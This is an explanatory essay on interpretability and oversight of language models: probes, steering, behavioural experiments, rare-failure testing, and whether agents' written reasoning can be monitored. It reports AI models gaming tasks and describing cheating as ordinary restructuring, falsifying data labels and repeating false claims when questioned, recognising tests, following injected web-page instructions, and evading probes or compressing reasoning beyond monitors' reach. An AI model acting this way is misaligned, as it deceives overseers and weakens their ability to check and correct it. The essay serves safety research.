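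Activation oracles have a similar weakness. These are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it believes it is being tested. They are convenient when a researcher has a specific question, but the question suggests an answer. If a description produced without a question mentions Russian, at least the researcher did not suggest it. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, slightly rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

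### Probes that track the wrong thing

A probe cannot invent an explanation, but it can respond to something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. If most of the lies in its training examples are short, it may learn to detect short answers. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent a simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different set of texts. Henry, who builds probes, says they detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. He would first test whether a probe still works when the prompt or task changes.

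Steering partly answers this objection. If a direction only accompanied the suspicion of being tested, changing it should not affect behaviour, but in Sonnet 4.5 it did. However, this evidence comes from particular experiments, and a monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has tried. A model might also learn to avoid detection. Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. Developers can limit this danger by not training models against their monitors.

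### Whether practical tests crowd out understanding

Others object to the change of priorities itself. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for how they will be useful. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would do for the world, and would have found it even harder if they had considered only projects that might be useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that measuring interpretability against simpler methods favors whichever methods win the comparison, and these may not be the ones that produce understanding.

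One reply was that most progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risk a lot should usually prefer them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also suggest exploring freely for a limited period, about two weeks on their own team, and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. They do not want all work on full reverse engineering to stop, and call it "one bet among several".

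However, their favourite example gives the critics some support. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the practical result came later. Lindsey's team generally works this way, and finds objective tasks useful for checking a discovery but not for guiding the search. The DeepMind researchers think the team can work this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, which few others have.

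### What a partial tool can miss

None of these methods can show that a model has no hidden problem. A probe finds only what it was built to find, and a natural language autoencoder reads one layer at one token and loses part of the information there. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may not be able to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

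The compute required also limits coverage. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which many agents produce. Probes need little enough compute to run continuously, but they detect only concepts that someone has thought of. Anthropic already bases monitors in its products on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

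Nanda agrees that interpretability will miss many things but argues that it is still worth having as one safeguard among several. Suppose a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning catches 80 per cent of harmful attempts and an internal monitor catches 50 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, only 10 per cent of attempts get past both. If the internal monitor catches only attempts that the first also catches, 20 per cent get past, the same as without it. The value of a partial tool depends on how often it succeeds where the other safeguards fail, and developers can measure this only on the kinds of misbehaviour they already know how to produce.

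## The view that models should be studied from the outside and from the top down

Probes, steering and natural language autoencoders start with a model's activations. Some researchers would start with the model's behaviour instead, or with broad patterns across many activations, and study its smaller parts later, if at all.

### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, in which many components affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track individual air molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up what every neuron contributes.

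Proponents of this view also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is unlikely to capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it about a billion times shorter. If so short a text captured everything, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A summary can still describe the main patterns, but it leaves out unusual cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

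Third, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to the field's record, calling the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so the maps could hardly reflect what the network had learned. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

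The essay recommends representation engineering, which looks for concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. The method resembles the probes and steering that DeepMind's team now favours, so the two camps differ less in practice than the essay's title suggests. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, and the essay lists its uses but does not examine its failures as it does those of other methods.

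### What mechanistic researchers reply

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) makes the same comparison with biology as Olah, and adds that networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them. Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability research has a poor record. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better versions of another kind of language model.

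*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that understanding a model completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. But it draws a different lesson from physics, where an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain and heat. If networks separate into levels in the same way, a researcher might describe each token by a handful of high-level behaviours and check those for deception. The essay presents this as plausible but does not predict that it will happen.

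Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because they have equations for pressure, temperature and wind. Nobody has found comparable equations for language models, so the weather comparison does little to settle whether models should be studied from the top down. Looking inside models may be one way to find the right quantities for such equations.

The argument about length, like the reader's objection to Gao's essay, counts mainly against complete explanations. An explanation of how a model looks up a capital city doesn't have to list the capitals. The worry about unusual cases remains, because an explanation based on typical prompts may fail on unusual ones. The verdict on the field's record has held up less well, because internal tools have helped trace Claude's foreign-language replies to faulty training examples since the essay appeared.

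### A pair of ciphers

Behavioural researchers change one thing about a prompt, keep the rest fixed and compare the outputs. They can draw hypotheses about what to change from the task the model was trained on. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text than on rare tasks that are no harder.

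They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "But this time" into "Ohg guvf gvzr", and a shift of 2 turns it into "Dwv vjku vkog". The correct answer to both prompts is the same three words, and the rules differ only in the size of the shift. But people on internet forums often use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while the shift of 2 is rare.

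GPT-3.5 decoded 21 per cent of the messages with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain this. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that a larger shift takes more steps if the model moves through the alphabet one letter at a time, so a shift of 13 should be harder than a shift of 2.

The prediction did not hold perfectly. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the text collection the researchers searched. They suggest that shifts of 1 and 3 appear more often in tutorials, which may have made up more of GPT-4's training text. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

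The researchers also varied how probable the answer was. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A program that followed the rule would do equally well on both. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same tendency in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. That training reduced the effect but may not have removed it.

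All these models are now old, and their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate today's models are. The method is still useful because it uses facts about a model's training to predict where the model will fail, without access to its weights.

### Changing one factor at a time

Shopping agents suit this kind of experiment because researchers can set every price, rating and label. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 percentage points. When the researchers gave both products the same price and rating, the preference for the formerly cheaper one largely disappeared in all the models, so the price itself had caused it, rather than something that tends to go with a low price, such as the brand.

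In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), raising a product's rating by 0.1 increased its chance of selection from 10 per cent to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 26 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 16 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents also favoured certain positions in the product list, which differed between models.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) explains how such an effect can mislead. Suppose an agent always buys whichever of two headphones is listed first, and each is listed first in half of the trials. Each gets 50 per cent of the purchases, as if the agent were indifferent, although its choices are predictable. The researchers therefore looked at each position separately and measured the value of the first place as a price difference. The first place was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price for the models that responded to prices, 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 per cent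 for two small models that barely responded to prices.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether longer reasoning helps. It gave seven models questions whose answers were uncertain, along with matched questions that had definite answers. It told the models, at random, to reason at greater or lesser length. Telling them to reason longer lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by 17.3 percentage points and made no difference on the others. The researchers had registered this prediction before collecting the data.

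Individual models differed widely from the average. The effect was clear in three Qwen models and reversed in phi3.5. Results for two frontier models were in the same direction as Qwen's, but neither was conclusive. The result for Mistral was also inconclusive. Given this variation, it would be wrong to conclude that every model should think less about uncertain questions.

When the researchers compared answers by the number of steps the models had taken, longer reasoning seemed to help. But a model partly determines how long it reasons, so that comparison mixes the effect of length with the effects of whatever led the model to reason for that long. Randomly assigning the instructions avoids this problem.

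### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict well in familiar cases without having learned the rule that produced them. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

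1. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict each next position. On new systems, it explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.
2. They trained the model further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should need few examples, but its predictions for the other points were poor.
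3. They repeated the force task on about 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. In five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part.

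The test could have been unfair, because force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the training examples, so the model only had to infer how force changes with distance. They also tried the same task with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The program that searched for a formula recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, which showed that the search could succeed.

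Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers also trained a model to draw the board, the drawn board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The model had apparently kept track of only enough to choose a legal move.

A smaller test covered the commercial models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that those values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. The test is weak evidence about language models in general, because it used only five solar systems and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

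### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. The model never learned an accurate map of the positions, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity.

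Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a(\vec r_t)$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. Two positions are not enough to fit an ellipse, since many ellipses around the sun pass through the same two points.

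The researchers trained linear probes to read both kinds of quantity from the activations. The numbers below are the share of the variation that the probes explained:

| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the model with a short memory seems to have learned Newton's method, while the one with a long memory seems to have learned Kepler's. Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, but the switch between the two patterns is hard to explain any other way. The result also shows that transformers can learn to represent forces, so not all of them fail in the way that Vafa and colleagues found.

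The model that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, because a hundred points average out the noise better than two. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that had not learned the law. A behavioural test could probably distinguish them. For example, if something pushed the planet halfway through its orbit, a model that fits one ellipse to positions from before and after the push would become less accurate. But whoever designs such a test has to think of both methods first.

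### Why no set of tests settles the rule

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a more general form of this problem. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and an invented operation called quus, which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models. It argues that new test questions prove little if they closely resemble the training data, and that a model that has learned addition should also handle numbers longer than those in its training data, or at least get worse only gradually.

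Testing longer numbers rules out some alternatives, but another version of quus could always start to differ from addition beyond the longest number tested. Even testing every possible sum would not distinguish the Clock and Pizza networks, which both answer all of them correctly but compute the answers differently. Knowing a rule that fits a model's answers is therefore different from knowing how the model computes them. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly note that some models answer a psychological questionnaire much as people do, but that nobody knows how far the underlying processes are alike.

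In practice, researchers can often exclude the alternatives they take seriously. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on abstract rules in which tokens fill certain roles. In some training sets, each token always had the same role, so a model could succeed by memorising which token went where. The test reversed the roles. Models trained on these sets with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, as expected if they had memorised the roles. Those with a larger vocabulary passed, which is good evidence that they had learned the rule.

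### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a model fails on one request in a million, at random. If $p$ is the failure rate, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, researchers need

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, that is about three million tests. After one million tests, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of having seen no failures. At that failure rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand failures daily. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion tests.

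Benchmarks are much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But Kaur also calculates that a clean result on AdvBench is 0.77 times as likely if a model fails once in 1,000 requests as if it fails once in 2,000, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about which of those rates is correct.

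Researchers can learn more by searching for failures than by sampling requests at random. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a team that can make an unsafe model misbehave in 90 per cent of attempts and a safe one in 10 per cent. One failed attempt to cause misbehaviour would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark for a failure rate of one in 1,000. This depends on the difference between the two percentages, because if the team succeeded equally often against both models, its results would not help to tell them apart.

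In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that no test has yet produced. A request that the model has refused every time so far may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. For many of their tests, they calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear. They then look at how the highest probability found among the requests grows as the number of requests increases.

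They extrapolate a pattern in which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 10 requests has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$. Among 100,000 requests, it should shrink by another third, to about $-2.67$, a probability of roughly one in 460.

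When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding where to look, but a tenfold error is large for deciding whether to release a model. The researchers based the forecasts on only the ten riskiest requests in the test set and assumed that real requests would resemble the test requests.

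This last assumption is a problem for all sampling. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that misbehave under a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. It proves that no evaluator who sees only outputs can reliably estimate the risk if the condition is expected to occur only a few times during testing. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is one example, and repeating the same sort of test a million times would not help.

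### Small changes of wording

Van Duijn and colleagues report that word order or a comma in the prompt can change a model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers because the software picks tokens at random. When a model answers two prompts differently, the cause may therefore be incidental wording or chance instead of the factor under study.

Researchers can account for chance variation in a model's answers by repeating each test. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and three other models on six scenarios, each in an academic and a practical version, and ran each version ten times per model. This produced 480 answers, each from a separate session so that none could influence another.

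Researchers can deal with the effects of wording by varying it deliberately. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this for agents that play economic games with one another. One set of changes alters only how the agents' information is presented. For example, an agent may read the history of the game as a story instead of a table, or see its two options in the opposite order. If a conclusion about cooperation changes when the table becomes a story, it depended partly on how the history was presented.

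The Chinchilla result showed that mechanistic researchers have the same difficulty. Behavioural tests are usually easier to repeat, so researchers who use them have less excuse for relying on a single wording.

### What behavioural evidence establishes

Behavioural evidence is strongest when it proves that a model can do something. If a model gives instructions for a dangerous chemical, and does so again when researchers repeat the test, they do not need to explain its weights to show that it can. A randomised experiment can also establish that a feature of the prompt, such as a price, affects the model's choices, at least on average over the prompts tested. Tests can also refute the claim that a model follows a particular rule. If a model's answers on a force task imply five different laws of gravity, the model is not applying Newton's law to that task.

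Outside evidence can also predict behaviour well. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read one attempt by a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to solve a problem, and predicted how much removing each part of the problem would affect the smaller model's answer. On three sets of problems, their predictions had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.80 with the actual effects. A forecaster trained for this task reached 0.66 to 0.84, while a probe at a single location in the network never exceeded 0.26. Such a probe is a weak baseline, however, and better internal tools might predict more accurately.

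Potts defends interpretability but concedes that most gains in safety so far seem to have come from behavioural tests, changes to training and careful software design. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users extremely. People noticed this in its answers, and the company corrected it through further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible for the flattery. To judge a model's risk today, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it fail. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because such tests will eventually break down as models take on tasks with higher stakes and face more determined adversaries.

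## The view that agents can be read because they reason in language

People usually explain each other's actions without knowing anything about neurons. For example, someone takes an umbrella to work because they expect rain and want to stay dry. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that people can explain language model agents in the same way. The
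 kind of agent they describe keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences in a file, and the program around the model uses these sentences to determine what the agent does next. Anyone who opens the file can find out what the agent is trying to do and how, even if the network that wrote the sentences remains a black box.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish personal processes from subpersonal ones. An agent's beliefs, desires and plans are personal, and explanations at this level give reasons. The calculations that turn a prompt into a plan are subpersonal, like the firing of neurons in a brain, and remain as hard to interpret as ever. They accept that their proposal may do little for mechanistic interpretability, but they think people can often manage without it. For example, investigators of hiring discrimination or police misuse of force ask those involved what they did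 and why.

The argument doesn't require agents to have real beliefs and desires, as long as they behave as if they did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast these agents with Gato, a single network trained to handle text, images and games. Gato has no sentences that function as its goals, so nobody can look up why it made a particular move.

They expected the benefit to be large. They started from an estimated chance of about 10 per cent that people lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results. Their two worked examples lower this to 1.9 and 0.05 per cent, partly because an agent that planned to seek power would have to write the plan down, where people or other AI systems could find it.

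### A day in Smallville

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language model agents in 2023. Each agent has a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals.

1. The program records what the agent observes, as sentences in a long file called the memory stream.
2. The model, GPT-3.5, scores the memories for importance and picks out those that are relevant to the present situation, because the whole stream is too long to use.
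3. From time to time the model draws general conclusions from the memories, for instance about the agent's relationships. The program adds these to the stream.
4. Each day the model writes a detailed plan, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. The plan goes into the stream as well.

One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. Sam spent the day asking other residents for their votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing the campaign. Someone who wants to know why Sam started a particular conversation can look up Sam's goal and plan for the day. They could also predict that Sam would stop asking for votes if the town cancelled the election.

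However, the memory stream doesn't show how the model scored each memory's importance. A reader of the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted online noted that people plan using beliefs and desires stored in their brains as well as those they put into words, and asked how much of this can be captured in text. A language model's weights also hold much that no agent's file contains. For example, Claude's weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, which can influence a plan without appearing in the agent's notes.

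### Three assumptions

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider what could happen if an agent contained a much more advanced model that had developed goals of its own. Asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly served those goals instead. They did not find this very worrying, for reasons that rest on three assumptions:

- The model does not know that it drives an agent. Nobody tells it that its outputs lead to actions, so it has no incentive to mislead and no idea which answers would steer the agent.
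- Nobody trains the model's weights for the agent's task. The agent gets its goal from an English instruction instead of a reward, and the weights stay fixed while it works. The model could therefore pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.
- Unfaithful reasoning, which leaves out what actually caused an answer, is a weakness of older models that newer ones no longer have.

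They also suggested keeping the model at about the level of GPT-4 and improving the agent's memory and tools instead. The companies improved the model, memory and tools, so the advanced model that was then hypothetical now exists.

### What the model can tell about its situation

The first assumption no longer holds for the agents that companies sell. The prompt for OpenAI's Codex, for example, lists the agent's tools and permissions, which gives the model a fairly good description of the agent it is part of.

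Models also often recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model in September 2026, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent of samples at the very high setting.

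Anthropic has a measure of evaluation awareness that does not depend on what the model writes, described in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator uses interpretability tools to review each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects an awareness of being tested to a particular choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures do not show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about this.

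A model can understand its situation without having a motive to deceive anyone, so the failure of the first assumption doesn't refute the argument. But it does remove one reason to think that a model would have no way to promote its own goals.

One of Apollo's tests was somewhat like the party planner case. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This fits quite well with explaining Astra's behaviour by its reasons, since a new reason changed what it did. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions about the falsified data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims, so its account of what it had done was unreliable. Apollo considers the low rate of falsification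 weak evidence of good behaviour because Astra so often suspected it was being tested.

### Reasoning shaped by rewards

The second assumption is still partly true, since an agent's weights usually stay fixed during a task. But companies now use reinforcement learning to train models in advance to reason and act well. A model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

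*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains how training affects the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The paper is by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. When people simply ask an ordinary model to think step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the result, so the model has no direct incentive to leave an intention to cheat out of its reasoning. In this respect, training has made the reasoning more informative than it was in 2023.

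Models' written reasoning has been surprisingly explicit. When models exploited a flaw in a task, they often wrote things like "Let's hack". One model that followed malicious text on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Reading such passages can reveal misbehaviour that might look like an error from the actions alone.

Reinforcement learning also brings back a problem that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents avoided. In their example, developers trained a program to steer a boat in a racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a language agent would be told to try to win and would understand what that meant. A model trained by reinforcement learning has an instruction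 of this kind in the agent's file, but it also has habits that earned rewards in training, and those are stored in its weights.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes a subtler version of this problem. With enough training on very hard objectives, a model that generally has well-meaning thoughts can learn to distort them until they justify whatever achieves the goal. Its reasoning would then still read like that of a well-meaning agent.

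Korbak and colleagues list several ways the reasoning could become less useful to readers. Much more training on results alone might lead models away from ordinary English. Companies might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which could make it less faithful. Even training that only improves the final answers may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New kinds of network might also reason at length in their activations without writing any of it down.

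### Causes the reasoning does not mention

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that if someone asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, the ones it listed would reliably match the changes it would make to the plan in different circumstances. Researchers can test this kind of faithfulness by changing something in a prompt. If the change affects the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They added a biasing remark to multiple-choice questions, for instance that the user thought the answer was (B). The models sometimes argued for an answer because of the remark, but never mentioned the remark in their reasoning.

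Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the prompts in a language agent would not contain such remarks. They also tried similar prompts on GPT-4, which gave neither wrong answers nor wrong reasoning, so they doubted that the result applied to newer models. This second reply was reasonable at the time, but it rested on a brief check of one model.

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models still often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that written reasoning is incomplete, but they also point out that most such experiments involve simple questions, where a model can use a hint without any written reasoning. An unmentioned hint shows that a model doesn't always write down what influences it, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that the model could not do without writing.

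The reply about biased prompts has fared no better, because agents constantly read other people's opinions in messages, files and web pages. In one of OpenAI's tests, the researchers add a patient's opinion to a health question and check whether another model can tell from the reasoning that the opinion had an effect. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. In most of the tests where Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, the difference largely disappeared when both models reasoned at greater length, but not in this one. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so people who read only the answers would have been better informed about Astra than about Sol.

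People also sincerely give reasons that leave out what influenced them, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that agents are no worse than people in this respect. That is a fair defence of explaining agents by their reasons, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to rely on those reasons for safety. Even with people, companies hire auditors to check the books rather than rely only on an accountant's explanations.

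### How much GPT-6 Astra writes down

OpenAI measured how much a reader can learn from Astra's reasoning by giving a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. The question might be whether a hint influenced its answer, which method it used to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw the reasoning alone, the actions alone or everything. OpenAI scored it by a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

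$$g^2 = \text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every case with the behaviour but scores zero, because it clears none of the others.

On average, Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less information than Sol's at most reasoning lengths. The main cause is that Astra's reasoning is shorter, often omits the evidence the monitor needs, and is more often empty or nearly empty. Wording also explains some of the difference. In coding tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate.

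The British government institute AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI included the results in the same document. AISI measured how difficult a competition maths problem a model can solve half of the time without writing any reasoning, and expressed that difficulty as a length of time. Both organisations also tested how well the models control the form of their reasoning, for example by asking them to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem.

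| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row matters most here, because people who read a model's reasoning cannot see what it can do without writing. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Even if the true figure were half as large, it would still be more than four times Sol's.

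The other rows matter because readers have less reason to trust text that a model can shape at will. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said people could monitor models by their reasoning because models have to write it out to do hard tasks, and because they struggle to suppress information even when told to. The second reason has weakened quickly. On OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.5 obeyed the instruction only 1.7 per cent of the time, but Astra's control over its reasoning increased greatly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, though it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward Astra for the content of its reasoning.

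The reasoning is also becoming harder to read. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases of unclear meaning. Preliminary evidence suggests that it becomes less clear in the later steps of a long task, which would affect agents in particular. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

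Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on written reasoning less and less, and gives three causes. Models have become much more capable without it, and better at manipulating their own reasoning. The third cause is specific to agents, whose reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Companies have to train models to communicate and use tools properly, which makes it harder to avoid training the reasoning too.

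People outside OpenAI see only a summary of the reasoning. The company originally hid the full text partly to avoid pressure to make it look good. In AISI's tests, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Agents still have files that anyone can open, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagined, but much of the reasoning behind each entry is available only to the developer.

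### What hard tasks force into the text

The best argument for reading an agent's reasoning comes from the structure of the transformer. In a forward pass, information moves only upwards, from each layer to the next. A network with $L$ layers can therefore carry out roughly $L$ steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Later positions can look up what earlier ones computed, but only from the same height or higher in the stack. The result of the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token in the text. If the model writes $T$ tokens, the longest possible chain of steps grows to about

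$$L\times T$$

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so 500 tokens of reasoning would allow a chain of up to 48,000 steps instead of 96. Each token also carries little information, since a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits.

A model can't complete a task that requires a long enough chain of steps without writing out some of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human text and, by default, write their reasoning in language people can understand. If the most dangerous actions need long planning, some of that planning should be visible.

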